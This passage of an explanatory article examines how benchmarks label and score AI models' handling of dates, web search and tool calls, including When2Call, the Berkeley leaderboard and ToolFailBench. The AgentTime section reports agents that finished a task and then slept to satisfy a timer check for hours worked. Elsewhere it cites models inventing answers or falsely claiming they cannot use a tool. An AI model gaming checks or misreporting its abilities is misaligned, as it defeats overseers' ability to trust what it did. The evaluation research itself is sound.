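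The benchmark scores the format of an answer separately from its correctness, and the two scores can move in opposite directions. When the prompt spelled out the required format, the share of Microsoft's Phi-4 answers with a valid format rose from 74.6% to 97.8% on the generated questions, but the share of correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. On the 500 natural questions, the same change raised both the share with a valid format, from 54.0% to 100.0%, and the share of correct answers, from 28.0% to 45.0%. A developer who saw only the valid-format rates would think the new prompt had helped on both sets of questions.

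Some of the benchmark's labels are also faulty. Of the 1,134 generated questions about ambiguous times, 964 have a label that lists the same instant twice, which the scoring code reduces to a single time. If those questions really are about repeated times, a model that gives both instants fails and a model that gives just one can pass. This affects almost 10% of the generated set. The labels were made by construction, meaning that each label follows from how the case was made. Errors in the code can still make such labels wrong, even when it uses a standard time-zone library, as it did here.

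*It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions about time, lists the relative date "last Tuesday" among the expressions AI agents fail to resolve. Some relative dates have no agreed meaning. On a Wednesday, "next Friday" means two days away to some people and nine days away to others. A benchmark has to pick one reading, and if the prompt doesn't specify which, a model that uses the other will fail.

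Date formats also vary by country, so 03/04/2027 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) turned 750 English questions into 15,000 by translating them and changing the date format or calendar. This is an easy way to find formats that a model misreads, but the 15,000 questions are not independent cases because many are versions of the same original.

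### Models that know the date and don't use it

Suppose a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, saves notes on how to prepare, and returns to the conversation on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. The check-up date has passed, but the conversation doesn't show whether the user went. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built cases like this in Chinese in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*. They kept the conversation and final question the same and changed only the date on a virtual clock. The label depends on whether that date falls before the appointment ("upcoming") or after it ("passed, outcome unknown").

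The experiment tests separately whether a model can compute a date, find out the date and use it. Four of the five models got at least 69 of 70 simple questions right when the dates were in the prompt. The same four called the clock tool in 157 of 168 conversations where the prompt left out the date, and in 30 of 168 where the prompt included it. So they could do the arithmetic, and they usually called the tool when they needed the date and not when they already had it.

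They often failed to use it. In 92 conversations where the appointment had passed and the model had called the clock, 42 replies still treated the appointment as upcoming. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Called the clock after the appointment had passed | Still treated it as upcoming, among scored replies that followed a clock call |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 |
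| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 |

A check based only on whether the model called the clock would rate DeepSeek-V4-Flash above hy3, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave far worse advice. Reading the reasoning wouldn't have solved this either, because 116 of 346 responses across three versions of the test contained reasoning that the date had passed, followed by advice to prepare for the appointment anyway.

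Putting the current date in the prompt cut the number of replies that treated a past appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. When the software also compared the dates and told the model that the appointment had passed, the number fell from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. That comparison takes one line of code, so a developer whose product stores appointments can do it for the model.

The fix exposed another possible error, which is treating the appointment as completed when the user might have missed it. A keyword check found wording associated with a completed event in 102 of the 189 replies that followed this message. The true number of errors is probably lower, because the keywords also matched hedged wording.

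Su and colleagues used a model judge to decide whether each reply treated the appointment as upcoming. A second judge agreed on 366 of 379 replies, which suggests the judging is consistent but doesn't show that people would agree with either judge. When assessing the advice as a whole, the judge rejected six replies that correctly dropped the old appointment but only asked which event the user meant. The rubric lists clarifying the event as acceptable guidance, so some of these rejections may be wrong. The verdict also changed between runs for 13 of the 48 cases that the researchers repeated.

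### When an earlier answer has gone stale

Time also matters when a user asks again about something the model has already looked up. An hour-old share price needs another lookup, but the radius of the Earth doesn't. No calendar rule gives the label for the cases in between, so *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses people's judgements as the labels.

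The researchers wrote example conversations with tool calls, had GPT-4o generate more like them, and kept 1,864 after filtering. Each had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions, choosing between answering directly and calling a tool, and could mark either choice as uncertain. The researchers scored the four options from 0 for "direct" to 3 for "tool", averaged the scores, and dropped every version with an average between 0.5 and 2.5. This removed 46% and left 1,112 labelled "tool" and 1,904 labelled "direct".

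The paper appears to swap the two cut-offs, since it assigns averages below 0.5 to "tool" even though 0 stands for "direct". The mistake is probably in the text rather than the data. Even without timestamps, most models called the tool more often on the "tool" cases, which would be odd if the labels were reversed.

A model that never called a tool would be right on 63% of the remaining cases, so the researchers averaged each model's accuracy on cases that needed a tool call with its accuracy on cases that didn't. Never calling a tool scores 50% on this measure, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%.

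These low scores are striking because people were confident about the cases that remained. The reported agreement between annotators, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 where 1 is perfect, is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers calculated it before or after dropping the uncertain cases, and dropping them would raise it. A real assistant also has to choose in the other 46% of cases, where either choice may be acceptable.

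Timestamps mostly made the models call tools more often, including when people preferred a direct answer. Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few of the others. Further training on part of the dataset greatly improved several small open models. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the appointment test suggests that performance can change a lot between versions.

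### Working for a requested length of time

Users also give times to AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own. Checking whether an agent followed "Work on this for an hour" seems to need only a timer and a label of 60 minutes. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents instructions like this on 222 tasks, asking for between about a minute and 60 hours of work. They kept the timer outside the agent's working environment so the agent couldn't change it.

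If a pass means finishing within 5% of the requested time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 39%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 4%. Fable ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long.

The agents also had to estimate how long they had taken. When the researchers removed information about time from the record of a run, the typical error grew by a factor of 5 for Sol, 2.5 for Astra and 1.9 for Fable. Much of the agents' apparent sense of time therefore came from reading timestamps. A test of whether an agent can tell the time should record which clocks and timestamps it could see.

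The timer check also has a false pass, much like "I cannot set a reminder for 7:00 PM". An agent that works for ten minutes and sleeps for fifty passes a check for an hour's work. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed and could classify, 14 had apparently finished the task and then explicitly slept. Code can search the transcript for sleep commands, but it would be much harder to detect an agent that spent those fifty minutes rereading a finished answer.

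## When a chatbot should search the web

People seldom say whether a chatbot should search the web before answering their question. It is simple to check whether the chatbot searched, because a search leaves a tool call in the transcript. Labelling whether it should have searched is harder, because the right choice depends partly on what the model already knows, which differs between models.

### Testing both directions

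When Anthropic built evaluations for web search in its chatbot, Claude.ai, it wanted the model to stop searching needlessly but still do extensive research when a question needs it. The evaluations cover queries that require a search, such as finding the weather, and queries the model should answer from what it already knows, such as "who founded Apple?"

The test set needs both queries that call for a search and queries that don't. A model that searched before every reply would score 100% on a set of weather queries alone. A team choosing between prompts by this score would favour changes that made the model search more, and could end up with a model that, in Anthropic's words, "searches for almost everything". A model that never searched would do well on a set made up only of questions like the one about Apple.

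Even with both kinds of query, the team had to revise the prompts and the evaluation many times, and it still adds cases as new problems appear. Anthropic's post doesn't include the number of cases or the scores.

One likely reason for so many rounds is that a prompt rarely changes only one kind of error. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with When2Tool, a benchmark of tasks such as arithmetic, looking up facts and predicting what a program prints. Each type of task comes in easy, medium and hard versions, and code compares the answers with exact solutions. By default, the six open models tested called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

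Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly cut the average number of calls by 0.55 per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. Accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on the easy tasks and 11.1 on the hard ones, where the models usually needed the tools. A team that tested only for unneeded calls would have counted this prompt as a success.

The evaluation needs revising because some labels are debatable. "Who runs Apple?" differs from "Who founded Apple?" by one word, but its answer can change over time. The model should probably search, though some people would accept an answer from memory that mentioned how old the information was. Anthropic advises writing cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and this case might not meet that standard. Revising labels and prompts together is also risky. If a team relabels the cases its model fails,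 the score rises even though the model hasn't changed. Running the old prompt against the new labels shows how much of a gain came from relabelling.

A check that only records whether the model searched will also pass a model that makes one search for a question that needs several. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on answerable questions rose as the model was allowed more searches, up to about seven, and then levelled off. Testing whether a model meets Anthropic's goal of preserving extensive research therefore requires a separate check, perhaps on the number of searches or on the facts in the answer.

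### How half of all searches can be unneeded

Suppose a model has a correct-trigger rate of 90% and a correct-non-trigger rate of 90%. As with the shop assistant's lookups, its precision (here, the share of its searches that are needed) depends on how many queries need one:

| Queries that need a search | Needed searches made | Unneeded searches made | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
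| 300 of 1,000 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The top row is a balanced test set. If only 10% of live queries need a search, half of the same model's searches are unneeded. With $\pi$ for the share of queries that need a search, $t$ for the correct-trigger rate and $r$ for the correct-non-trigger rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

When $\pi$ is small, precision depends mostly on $r$. At a live share of 10%, the model in the table would have to refrain correctly on 98.9% of the queries that don't need a search for nine in ten of its searches to be needed. A small test set can't establish that, because even if the model passes 99 of 100 "should not search" cases, the Wilson interval for $r$ runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%, and precision in live use could be from about 65% to 98%.

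A balanced set is still a good way to measure the two rates, because a random sample of 100 live queries would contain only about ten that needed a search, too few to measure under-triggering well. Developers should then calculate precision for the live mix, and they will often want many more "should not search" cases than "should search" ones. Whether 50% precision is acceptable depends, as with canvas, on how much harm each error does. The chatbot may give someone last year's train times if it fails to search, whereas a needless search may waste only a few seconds.

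To estimate the live share, developers have to label a random sample of real queries from the same product. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) analysed 825,000 ChatGPT interactions donated by 300 users, and logs like these could give an estimate for ordinary chat. Queries from a dedicated search product would give a different estimate. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 24,000 conversations through a search tab on a site for comparing chatbots, and notes that people ask more search-heavy questions there because they expect the model to search.

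### Running each query with and without search

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which queries need a search. "Who founded Apple?" is easy to label because nearly every model can answer it without searching. For a question about a minor politician or an old video game, a person would have to guess whether the model can.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, replace the guess with an experiment. They run each query three times: without the tool, with the model forced to use it, and with the model free to choose. The first two runs give a counterfactual label to compare with the model's decision in the third.

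Let $s_{\text{none}}(x)$ be the score, from 0 to 1, of the answer to query $x$ without search, and $s_{\text{forced}}(x)$ the score with forced search. The model needs help on $x$ if its unaided answer falls below some acceptable level $\theta$:

$$N(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad s_{\text{none}}(x) < \theta, \quad \text{otherwise} \quad N(x) = 0$$

The utility of searching is the change in score:

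$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{forced}}(x) - s_{\text{none}}(x)$$

For example, if 6 of 10 claims in the unaided answer are correct and 9 of 12 are correct after a search, the scores are 0.6 and 0.75. With $\theta$ at 0.9, the model needed help, and the search had a utility of 0.15. Utility can't exceed $1 - s_{\text{none}}(x)$, so a search can't improve a perfect answer. But need doesn't guarantee utility, because the search may find nothing helpful.

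If searching carries no penalty, the best policy in hindsight is to search whenever $\Delta(x)$ is above zero. If each search carries a penalty, measured on the same scale as the score, $\Delta(x)$ has to exceed that penalty.

Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 500 names and terms taken from the donated ChatGPT logs, asking for a paragraph about each. The scores for four of the models were:

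| Model | No search | Forced search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (searched on 32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 did about equally well when it never searched, when it always searched, and when it chose whether to search. But search had large effects on individual queries that don't show up in the averages. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers sorted scores into low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 and above). Of the 150 answers that scored high without search, 48 (32%) dropped to a lower band when the model had to search. Of the other 350, search moved 154 up a band, left 188 unchanged, and moved 8 down.

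The label also depends heavily on what counts as an improvement. GPT-OSS-120B needed help on 350 of the 500 queries. Search raised its score on about 300, but moved the answer to a higher band on only 154. A model that searched on exactly those 154 would look perfect if only a higher band counted as an improvement, but would miss nearly half of the useful searches if any rise in the score counted. Developers have to choose a definition before they can report a correct-trigger rate.

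When the researchers repeated the test with Perplexity as the search provider, they counted search as useful on 173 queries. GPT-OSS-120B searched on 79 of these, a correct-trigger rate of 46%. It did not search on 262 of the other 327, a correct-non-trigger rate of 80%. In total, 65 of its 144 searches didn't help.

### How far to trust the hindsight score

GPT-5.5's own choices score 0.85, against 0.94 for the best choices in hindsight. This gap overstates how much the model could improve, because the hindsight choices are made with both scores known. No model could reach 0.94 by judgment alone, so Wu and colleagues present it as an upper bound.

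Some of the gap may also be chance. Suppose search makes no difference, and every answer scores 1 half of the time and 0.7 the other half. Never searching and always searching both average 0.85. Picking the better of the two answers to each query averages 0.925, because both answers score 0.7 only a quarter of the time. This is close to the pattern for GPT-5.5, which ran at temperature 1, so its answers would have varied between runs anyway. Developers who want counterfactual labels should run each query several times in each condition and compare the averages.

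A model also has to decide whether to search before it sees the results. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict need and utility from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the query. For most models, the classifiers for need were more accurate than the model's own statements about whether it needed help. The classifiers for utility gave only small, inconsistent gains. Sun and colleagues also found that need was easy to predict from activations. Need is probably the fairer basis for a label, since it seems harsh to fail a model for not predicting utility when a classifier trained to predict it can barely do so.

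The scores come from a model judge, GPT-4o, which splits each answer into separate claims and checks each claim with its own web search. The score is the share of claims it accepts. Three people reviewed GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers and agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts. Wu and colleagues treat this as a limited check, because so few disagreements give little evidence of how reliably anyone would catch a wrong verdict. The reviewers could also see each verdict before judging it, which probably raised their agreement rates.

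Scoring answers by their share of correct claims can also favour the less useful answer. Asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and scored 1. With search, it found pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, wrote about the club's history and scored 0.58. The counterfactual label is therefore "do not search", but a description of the colour would not help someone who wanted to know about the club. Vague statements are easier to get right than dates and places. An answer with no checkable claims scores 0, so "I don't know that name" gets the same score as an answer that is entirely made up.

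The researchers repeated the comparison for GPT-OSS-120B with ratings of completeness and relevance. Among answers that already had the top rating without search, forced search lowered the completeness rating of 11.4% and the relevance rating of 8.5%. Both shares are much smaller than the 32% for factual accuracy.

### Counterfactual labels expire

On the same 500 queries, searching was the better choice in hindsight for 39% with GPT-5.5 and 61% with GPT-OSS-120B, so the two models' labels differ on at least 110 queries. The labels also depend on the search provider. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching was better on 307 queries with Perplexity and 269 with Tavily, so at least 38 labels changed.

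The models differed more on 314 short factual questions that Wu and colleagues took from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. Forced search doubled GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.38 to 0.76 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57. GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.76 with the best choice, made in hindsight, of whether to search for each question, which implies that search corrected about 11% of its answers and spoiled about 19%. Scoring GPT-5.5 against GPT-OSS-120B's labels would have marked it down for skipping searches that made its answers worse.

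When2Tool shows the same problem with labels based on difficulty. Its easy tasks are meant to be solvable without tools, and the six models solved an average of 69.4% of them that way, compared with 54.4% of the medium tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones. But the figure for easy tasks ranged from 37.0% for Qwen3-1.7B to 82.8% for Qwen3-32B, so labelling every easy task "do not call" would be wrong for the smallest model most of the time.

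Sun and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by training a classifier on each and using it to steer Qwen3-4B's tool calls. The model-specific labels recorded whether Qwen3-4B had failed each task without tools, and the difficulty labels recorded whether the task was easy or hard. At one setting, the model-specific labels gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 tool calls per task, compared with 82.2% and 0.469 for the difficulty labels. At other settings neither was better on both measures, and the difficulty classifier had fewer training examples, so this is modest evidence for model-specific labels.

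Developers should therefore store a counterfactual label with the model version, the search provider and the date, and recompute it when any of these changes. Recomputing mostly takes compute, since no person has to relabel anything. But it makes progress hard to track. If a new model's correct-trigger rate rises from 80% to 85% on labels recomputed for it, the model may have become better at deciding whether to search, or its cases may have become easier.

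### The case for a fixed human label

A fixed label allows a fair comparison over time, and it can reward a good decision whatever the outcome. Suppose someone asks for today's weather in Phoenix in July. A model that answers "hot and sunny" without searching will often be right, and the counterfactual label is then "do not search", although the model had no way of knowing today's weather. A person would label the query "search" because the answer changes from day to day.

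Labels based on freshness can be made at scale. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025), trained linguists labelled factual questions "evergreen" if the answer stays the same or "mutable" if it changes. Most of the real questions, from users of an AI chat assistant, were mutable, so the researchers generated 1,449 evergreen ones to balance the set. Using a language model to label the questions would introduce errors. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 across seven languages, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.64.

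Freshness also matters for the counterfactual method, which needs correct reference answers. In one older question set, Beijing is the answer to which city will host the next Winter Olympics. Pletenev and colleagues listed Milan as the right answer in 2025, and that went out of date after the 2026 Games. A model that searched and found the current host would fail against either answer, and the question would be labelled "do not search". The Berkeley questions include "Who is the richest billionaire in China?", so outdated answers may account for part of GPT-5.5's drop.

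A small model may have to look up even a fact that never changes, such as the date of an obscure treaty. Searching can't answer some questions about the future, such as who will be US president in 2075. Xie and colleagues, who use that example, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because the answer was unknown, the premise was false or a detail was missing. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. By the researchers' cost measure, each correct response also cost twice as much. "Do not search" is a good label for the 2075 question whichever model is answering, but only until the answer can be known.

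People also want sources. A student who has to cite a source for the year Apple was founded can't use an answer the chatbot gives from memory, even if it's correct, but a score based only on accuracy would count the search as useless. The user's wording can also determine whether the chatbot should search. It should search when asked to "look up who founded Apple", but usually not when asked to "shorten this paragraph about Apple".

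Asking users which answer they prefer is a less reliable way to get these labels. In about 12,000 votes, Miroyan and colleagues found that people preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones. Labels taken from such votes would reward a chatbot for searching just to make its answers look well supported. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of that disagreement is reasonable, since only the user knows why they asked.

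The votes offer some support for basing the decision to search on the type of request. In ordinary chat, a model with search did about as well overall as one without. It did better on factual lookups and may have done slightly worse on requests to edit or process text, though that last difference could easily be chance (p = 0.077). On the search tab, the model without search did clearly worse.

Counterfactual runs, in which the model answers without searching, can also show that a human label of "do not search" is wrong. If the model keeps getting the query wrong, the person overestimated what it knows, and the check should accept a search. A "search" label given because the answer may have changed or the user wants a source should stand, even when the model happens to answer correctly from memory.

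## Calling a tool, asking a question or declining

A check on web search can make do with two labels because a chatbot that doesn't search will usually just answer. Many other tools leave the model several ways of not acting. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant "Where is my order?" and leaves out the order number, which the lookup tool requires. The assistant should ask for it. A developer with only two labels would store this case as "do not look up", and the check would pass all three of these replies:

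- "What's your order number?"
- "Your order will arrive on Thursday." (The assistant made this up.)
- "Sorry, I can't look up orders." (It can.)

A model can get full marks on cases where no tool call is needed because it is bad at using tools. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (Emanuilov, 2025) tested Bulgarian models on 120 cases of six kinds, using code to detect tool calls. The smallest model never called a tool, so it scored 0% on the three kinds of case that needed a call and 100% on the other three, including requests with a required detail missing. After training on tool use, it made the right call on 65% of the simplest requests, but its score on requests with missing details fell to 95%. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), the model Kimi came last of six on every measure except "no tool needed", where it scored 100%.

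### Questions that do not match the tool

The best-known test with two labels is the irrelevance category of the Berkeley leaderboard, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Each case pairs a question with functions that can't answer it, and the check passes any response without a function call. In one case, the user asks for the area of a 5 m by 7 m rectangle, and the available function draws circles. Version 4 of the benchmark has 240 of these cases and another 884 in its "live" collection, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*.

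The label is very reliable, since a function that draws circles clearly can't help with a question about area. But the check passes "35 square metres", "30 square metres" and "I can't calculate areas" alike. Many of the mismatches between tools and questions are also obvious, so a model can do well on this check and still struggle when a tool almost fits the question.

### How When2Call makes its labels

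*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) distinguishes three things a model can do instead of calling a tool: ask a follow-up question, say that it is unable to answer, or answer directly. The benchmark uses only questions that need live information, a database or specialised software, so a direct answer is treated as made up and is never the correct label.

The researchers started from questions that people had written for the Berkeley leaderboard, each with a known correct tool call. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, picked out the ones that needed a tool. Each of these could then become three test cases. Here is how that would work for an invented forecast tool that requires a city and a date:

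| Question | How the case is made | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Will it rain in Oslo on 12 December?" | Keep the original question | Call the tool |
| "Will it rain on 12 December?" | Pick a required parameter and have Mixtral rewrite the question without it | Ask |
| "How many people live in Oslo's flood zones?" | Show Mixtral the tool and have it write a related question the tool can't answer | Say unable |

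These labels come from how the cases were built. For the "ask" cases, the researchers used only tools with at least two required parameters, because with fewer, the rewriting could leave an almost empty question, such as "What is the current stock price?" with no company named. For the "unable" cases, they asked for a related question to keep the mismatch subtle. In one example, a model can search student records but gets a question about grades.

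The test set has 3,652 questions, of which 1,295 are labelled "call", 1,062 "ask" and 1,295 "unable". The model has no tools in 258 of them.

### Scoring four behaviours

Code can find a tool call in a transcript, but it can't reliably tell a follow-up question from a refusal or an invented answer. Ross and colleagues tried two workarounds.

The first is multiple choice. Each question comes with four written replies, one for each behaviour, and the software computes how probable the model finds each reply. The most probable one counts as the model's choice. Long replies have lower total probability simply because they contain more tokens, so the main accuracy figure uses log-probability per byte:

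$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(a)} \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_{<t})$$

For example, a 40-byte reply with a total log-probability of −20 scores −0.5. A 100-byte reply with a total of −30 scores −0.3, so it wins. This method takes little compute and needs no judge, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. It compares only four prewritten replies, and the model might have written something else.

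The second method lets the model reply freely and has GPT-4 Turbo sort the reply into one of the four behaviours. This only requires identifying what the reply does, without working out which behaviour would have been correct. To save money, the researchers used 300 questions for this method.

They concluded that multiple choice sometimes underestimates models trained on their data. One 8B model (8 billion parameters) scored 52.4 by multiple choice and 66.1 with the judge. These are macro F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each behaviour and average the results. The published counts reproduce 52.4 only if the average includes direct answers, which always score zero because they are never correct. The judged scores for GPT-4o can't include that zero, since its F1 of 61.3 would then be too high for its accuracy. If the 8B model's judged score also leaves out the zero, the fair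 comparison is about 70 by multiple choice against 66 with the judge, so multiple choice doesn't underestimate this model.

Developers who want to keep a deterministic check could also give the model two extra tools, one for asking the user a question and one for declining, so that code can read the choice from the transcript. But the extra tools might change how often the model asks.

### What the extra labels reveal

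The clearest results come from the 1,295 questions labelled "unable". Three models from 2024 chose as follows:

| Model | Called a tool | Answered directly | Asked a question | Said unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,030 | 100 | 115 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 478 | 162 | 599 | 56 |
| xLAM 7B | 314 | 249 | 568 | 164 |

A call/no-call check would pass Qwen on 817 of these questions, or 63%, but Qwen declined on only 4%. It usually asked for more details, which wastes the user's time if no answer would let the tool help. xLAM, a model built for tool calling, had the highest Berkeley irrelevance score of any open model in the study, at 79.8%, but the lowest When2Call accuracy, at 42.7%.

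Using only two labels, call and no call, loses much less information on the questions with a missing parameter. Qwen correctly asked for more information on 684 of these 1,062 questions and called a tool on 365. The other 13 replies were direct answers or refusals, so nearly every response without a call was correct.

When a question came with no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a tool call 67% of the time. Ross and colleagues got this rate down to 1.9% in a 4B model through preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and teaches it to favour one over the other. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the correct reply:

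| Training of the 4B model | When2Call accuracy | Called a tool when none was offered | Correct tool calls (Berkeley) | Berkeley irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool-use data | 47.8% | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| The same, with When2Call data added | 67.8% | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Existing data, then preference training on When2Call | 69.1% | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |

Fine-tuning made the model hold back from calling tools, even on requests that needed one. Preference training reduced this problem but didn't remove it. After preference training, the 8B model's rate of correct calls on the Berkeley questions barely changed, from 62.2% to 62.5%, but the number of When2Call's own "call" questions it got right fell from 1,261 to 992 of 1,295.

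Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *To Call or Not to Call*, ran When2Call on six newer models of 1B to 9B parameters and found the same bias toward calling. The models did well when they should have called a tool and much worse when they shouldn't have, with overall accuracy between 55% and 70%. In one example, the user asks for a song on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model calls the tool anyway.

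### When a rewritten question still has an answer

The rewriting can produce a wrong label. In the forecast example, removing the date instead of the city leaves "Will it rain in Oslo?" The tool requires a date, but the user doesn't have to supply one, because most people who ask this mean today. A model that calls the tool with today's date has done well, but it fails the check because the label is "ask".

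Ross and colleagues inspected 50 questions of each rewritten type against a checklist. They found no flaws in the "ask" questions, though the Wilson interval for the true flaw rate runs up to about 7%. They found flaws in 9 of the 50 "unable" questions, which gives an interval from 10% to 31%.

The paper gives the overall quality of the questions as 92% in one place and 82% in another. Nine flaws in 100 questions would make it 91%. The 82% figure covers only the "unable" questions and is more useful to anyone relying on that label.

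Three of the nine flawed questions had a partial answer that needed no tool. For example, one question in the benchmark asks for a specific forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone, and a model could reply that the trees will grow a moderate amount. The other six were vague or referred to something that nobody had mentioned. If a user asks about "the project" without having mentioned one, "Which project?" is a good reply, but the label is "unable". Such questions could account for some of Qwen's 599 follow-up questions but not most of them, because even the top of the interval for six in 50, about 24%, would be only around 310 questions.

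In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) checked similar labels more thoroughly. The Berkeley leaderboard includes longer conversations in which its designers removed a detail or a function from one turn, so that the model should ask. The leaderboard's scoring code skips that turn, so Liu and Han scored it themselves by comparing each conversation with the complete original. Before looking at any model's output, they read all 231 pairs in which the original request called for a change such as placing an order or moving a file.

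Eight labels were wrong, seven of them among the 114 pairs with a removed detail (6%). In three, the user had given the removed value earlier in the conversation. In two, the removed value was the user's own ID, which the tool didn't need because the user was already logged in. Code that searches the conversation for the removed value would catch the first kind of error, at least when the wording matches, but not the second.

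Another 27 pairs had a correct label that was too simple. In one, the user asks the assistant to lock the car doors and engage the parking brake, and only the door-locking function is missing. Engaging the brake and explaining the problem with the doors seems better than doing nothing, but it counts as a failure under the "ask" label. Liu and Han report scores both with and without credit for such partial actions.

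On the 223 remaining pairs, seven models from 2026 attempted the change in 83% to 98% of complete requests. When a request was missing something, they refrained from attempting the change in 52% to 78% of cases. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of refraining on incomplete requests, at 78.0%, but it also failed to act on 16.6% of the complete ones. Gemma 4 31B failed to act on only 2.2% of complete requests and refrained on 59.2% of incomplete ones.

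These rates count only calls that would change something. That matters for a model such as Qwen3.8-Max, which held back in 149 incomplete cases but looked something up first in 132 of them. In one, it checked the user's balance and watchlist before pointing out that the user hadn't said which share to buy. A check that counted every tool call as a failure would have scored this the same as a rash purchase.

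### Computing the label from a rule

Developers can avoid rewriting errors by writing both the question and the label from the same set of facts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, did this for questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They gave the room's state a number $v$, with 0 as the goal, and gave each tool an effect $e$ on the same scale. Using the tool is right if it brings the room closer to the goal:

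$$|v| - |v + e| > 0$$

A very dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so the result is 2 and the label is "yes". In a dangerously wet room, at +3, the same humidifier gives a result of −2 and the label is "no". Both questions require the same knowledge, but a model that answers "yes" to humidifiers regardless of the room will get the second one wrong.

The labels follow from the rule without error, but people may still disagree with the rule. In a slightly dry room, at −1, the humidifier overshoots to +1. The improvement is 0, so the label is "no". Models said "yes" to cases like this about as often as they did when the tool helped. Many people would probably say "yes" too, and switch the humidifier off early. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the models' boundary or the rule's is wrong.

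### Whether the model uses what the tool returns

When2Call tests only the model's choice of what to do. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) also tests whether the model uses the tool's result. The benchmark has 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't, drawn from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In the tasks that need a tool, a mock tool returns a value that differs from what the model probably remembers. For example, if the tool gives a share price of $247.83 and the model's training data suggests about $180, the answer shows which one the model used.

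The 750 responses get one of four labels: the model used the tool properly, skipped it, ignored its result, or added invented details. For the 250 tasks that don't need a tool, the labels are a correct direct answer, a wrong one, or an unneeded call. Some of the 19 models in the main comparison scored as follows:

| Model | Used the tool properly | Skipped it | Ignored its result | Made an unneeded call |
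|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

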